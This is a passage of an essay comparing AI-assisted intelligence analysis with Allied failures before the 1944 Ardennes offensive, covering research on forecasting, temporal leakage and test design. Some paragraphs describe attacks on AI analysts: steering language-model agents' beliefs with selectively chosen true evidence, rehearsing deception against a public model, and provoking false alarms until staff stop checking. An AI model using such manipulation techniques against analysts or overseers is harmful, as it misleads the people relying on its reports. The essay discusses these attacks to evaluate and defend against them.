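Other experiments also suggest that the method matters. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checking chains of reasoning found 31 per cent of omissions with a general instruction and 79 per cent when the instruction described the kinds of error to look for. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in both cases. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), however, a frontier model reviewing lists of acceptable answers was not detectably more likely to report missing items when a list was incomplete than when it was complete.

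A staff in 1944 could have used the same approach by listing what it would expect to hear from a panzer army waiting near Cologne and checking for each item. It would then have had to decide what a missing item meant. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this step. Its experiments gave a model a question and a set of records that did not mention the thing asked about. The correct answer was "no" if the records covered everything the question asked about and "unknown" if they did not. For example, if a title is missing from a conference's complete index, the answer is "no", but if it is missing from the top 20 search results, the answer is "unknown".

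Without special instructions, the three models answered "no" in 37 to 76 per cent of the cases where the right answer was "unknown". The Allied staffs made the same error if they took the lack of a warning in Ultra as proof that no attack was coming. Min and colleagues then explained the rule and asked the models to reason step by step. When the records were explicitly marked as complete or partial, the models answered both the complete and the partial version correctly in at least 94.9 per cent of matched pairs. When the models had to infer this from the type of source, they got both right in only 6 to 15 per cent of pairs.

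All three models were fairly small, so the strongest current ones may do better. The result still supports the easy precaution of attaching a statement of coverage to every source. Bletchley's traffic analysts recommended much the same for human readers in 1945. A note that the codebreakers could rarely read the main army key would have been more useful to a model, or to Bradley, than another week of signals without that note.

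### Forecasting

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on public questions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a tournament between AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026.

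The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people researchers selected for their unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them, and one ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving AI systems with human forecasts last collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute admits the same weakness. The Metaculus result is better evidence because its professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

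It is less clear how far these results apply to the Ardennes. In a tournament, someone has already written the questions, and usually nobody is hiding the answers. A good forecasting system might have given Bradley a sensible probability that more than ten German divisions would attack between Monschau and Echternach before Christmas, but someone would first have had to think of asking about that stretch of front.

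### Conflicting and deceptive reports

*HypoArena*, a set of 988 test cases, comes closer to this problem because the models must suggest explanations themselves. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the cases from documents such as research papers, accident investigations and company filings. They removed the conclusions, left the facts, and asked 15 models what might explain them. An AI judge then compared the answers in pairs, and its overall ranking closely matched that of human experts. Three models ranked above the explanations drawn from the original documents.

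Zhong and colleagues also let the models use techniques from a handbook for intelligence analysts. One was the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and checks each piece of evidence against all of them. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered that of another, which was among the top three, by almost 60. One problem was that candidate explanations could drop out along the way, so telling a model to follow a method for keeping rival hypotheses open does not guarantee that it will do so.

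The judge scored how well reasoned an explanation was, not whether it proved correct. Nobody had planted false evidence in the accident reports, whereas German planners had arranged much of what the Allies saw near Cologne. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies a deception more like the Germans'. Models acted as analysts of a feed of posts, gave their own reading of it, and then judged whether it supported a claim the manipulator had chosen. A manipulator can steer such a model with true statements, as the title indicates. The tests used older or smaller models, but checking each fact separately would not protect a stronger one, since every fact would pass.

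Better analysis might also fail to produce better decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI in intelligence work, found no paper that measured whether AI support made decisions faster or more accurate. Bradley's reaction to Strong shows why the quality of decisions needs to be measured separately from the quality of analysis.

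### Why asking a current model proves little

A current model given the evidence available on 15 December 1944 would very likely predict a German attack through the Ardennes, because its training data includes hundreds of accounts of the battle. Researchers call this temporal leakage, and it affects any backtest, meaning a test of a forecasting method on past events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that leakage takes many forms and makes claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust. This is another reason to prefer tournaments on events that have not yet happened.

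Telling a model to ignore later events only partly removes hindsight from its forecasts. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups, but they did better on events their training data could have covered. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap overall. It closed 91 per cent on business questions but only 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because people write so much about major political events. The instruction would presumably work poorly for the Ardennes offensive too.

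The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data stopped earlier, scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

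Reading a model's explanation is not a reliable way to check whether it used later knowledge. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits an explanation into claims and dates each one, which can expose open use of such knowledge. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, over 98 per cent of the explanations did not refer to later events, and the forecasts were still too good. A model could write a careful argument from the Meuse reconnaissance requests and still have chosen its conclusion because it knew the Germans attacked.

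### What a fair test would need

One solution is to use a model that has never read about the battle. Researchers have trained several models only on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists some, including Ranke-4B, a family with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and learned from English text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to transcribe scanned pages because these can insert present-day facts into old documents.

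These cut-offs seem to work. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and measures how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events are under it and similar models. The models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cut-off dates, whereas a modern model's results stayed fairly flat across time. For the Ardennes, the cut-off would have to fall before 16 December 1944 but late enough to include most of the war. A model with a 1946 cut-off would have newspaper reports of the attack in its training data. Historical models are also small and have far less text to learn from, so if one of them missed the attack, that would be weak evidence about what a much stronger model could do.

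The alternative is to disguise the case and give it to a strong modern model. The testers would change the names, dates, places and unit numbers, and perhaps turn the map around, then check whether the model had recognised the battle anyway. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, gives a model only a date and asks for an outcome, so a correct answer must come from memory. The testers could adapt this by asking the model which real battle the file resembled. They could also write a second version in which the evidence pointed to an attack in the north. If the model still predicted an attack through the quiet forest, it would be drawing on its memory of the Ardennes.

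The contents of the file matter as much as the disguise. Van Doren's 29 decrypts would make a very easy test because historians picked them out with hindsight. A fair file would also include the thousands of other signals, the false reports about Aachen and the night noises that meant nothing. Nobody can rebuild that file completely because many records are missing.

Testers could divide what survives into several files to find out where the benefit came from.

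| File given to the system | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| What Bradley's headquarters held on 15 December | Whether better analysis alone would have helped |
| What VIII Corps held on the same day | How much a staff could have inferred without Ultra |
| Both files, plus surviving reports that nobody forwarded | How much sharing information would have added |
| The western front in mid-October, after the Fifth Panzer Army's radio silence | Whether the system raises an alarm when no offensive is close |

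The test should also include many cases in which no attack followed, such as Egypt's exercise in May 1973. Otherwise a system that always predicted an attack would get a perfect score. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 50, and a system warns before 90 per cent of attacks but also in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 500 weeks it would give nine correct warnings and 49 false ones. A general who moved a division after every warning would be right about one time in six, and Bradley might well have begun to ignore the warnings before December.

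HypoArena has part of this design, since its builders removed conclusions and checked the files for leaks. But its accident cases all come from investigations of real accidents, so it cannot measure how often a model would predict a disaster when none was coming.

Researchers can also try to estimate the leakage and correct for it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines it as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error a model would make using only legitimate information. The method compares questions from before and after a model's training cut-off, so it suits recent events better than those of 1944, which all fall before the cut-off. The cleanest test is to record forecasts about current crises and wait for the outcomes, but large surprise attacks are rare, and it could take decades to collect enough.

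### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

An AI pipeline resembles Ultra when its users have learned to trust it and an enemy keeps the important evidence from it. The resemblance is closer if the users also rely on it to screen other reports, as Bradley's staff did with Ultra.

When a decrypt placed a panzer corps south-west of Cologne, one German had really sent that message to another, though the Allies could misunderstand it. An AI pipeline adds its own inferences and can state something that no source reported. Hut 3 added inferences too, but it generally marked them as its own. If a summary mixes inferences with source reports without marking them, the reader can't tell which is which.

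The earlier arithmetic assumed a source that never raises a false alarm, which is less realistic for an AI system. A second example keeps the 20 per cent chance of attack and the detection probability of 0.9, but the system also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of cases without an attack. After silence, the chance of an attack is 2.7 per cent, close to the earlier 2.4 per cent. After an alarm, it is 69 per cent instead of 100. Someone therefore has to check the alarms, and an enemy could deliberately cause false ones until the staff stopped checking.

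Hitler defeated Ultra largely by accident. The problem is worse with AI analysis, because an enemy who knows which model is in use may be able to rehearse a deception against a public version of it.

The defenders can rehearse too, which is the main way an AI pipeline is safer than Ultra. An agency can run its software on disguised files, remove a report to see whether the conclusion changes, or change an assumption and run the analysis again, whereas the Allies could not stage a German offensive to test whether Bletchley Park would detect it. Williams's forecast, for instance, depended on whether Hitler or Rundstedt was running the war. A modern staff could run the whole file under each assumption in an afternoon and compare the results, but someone would still have to decide which man was in command.
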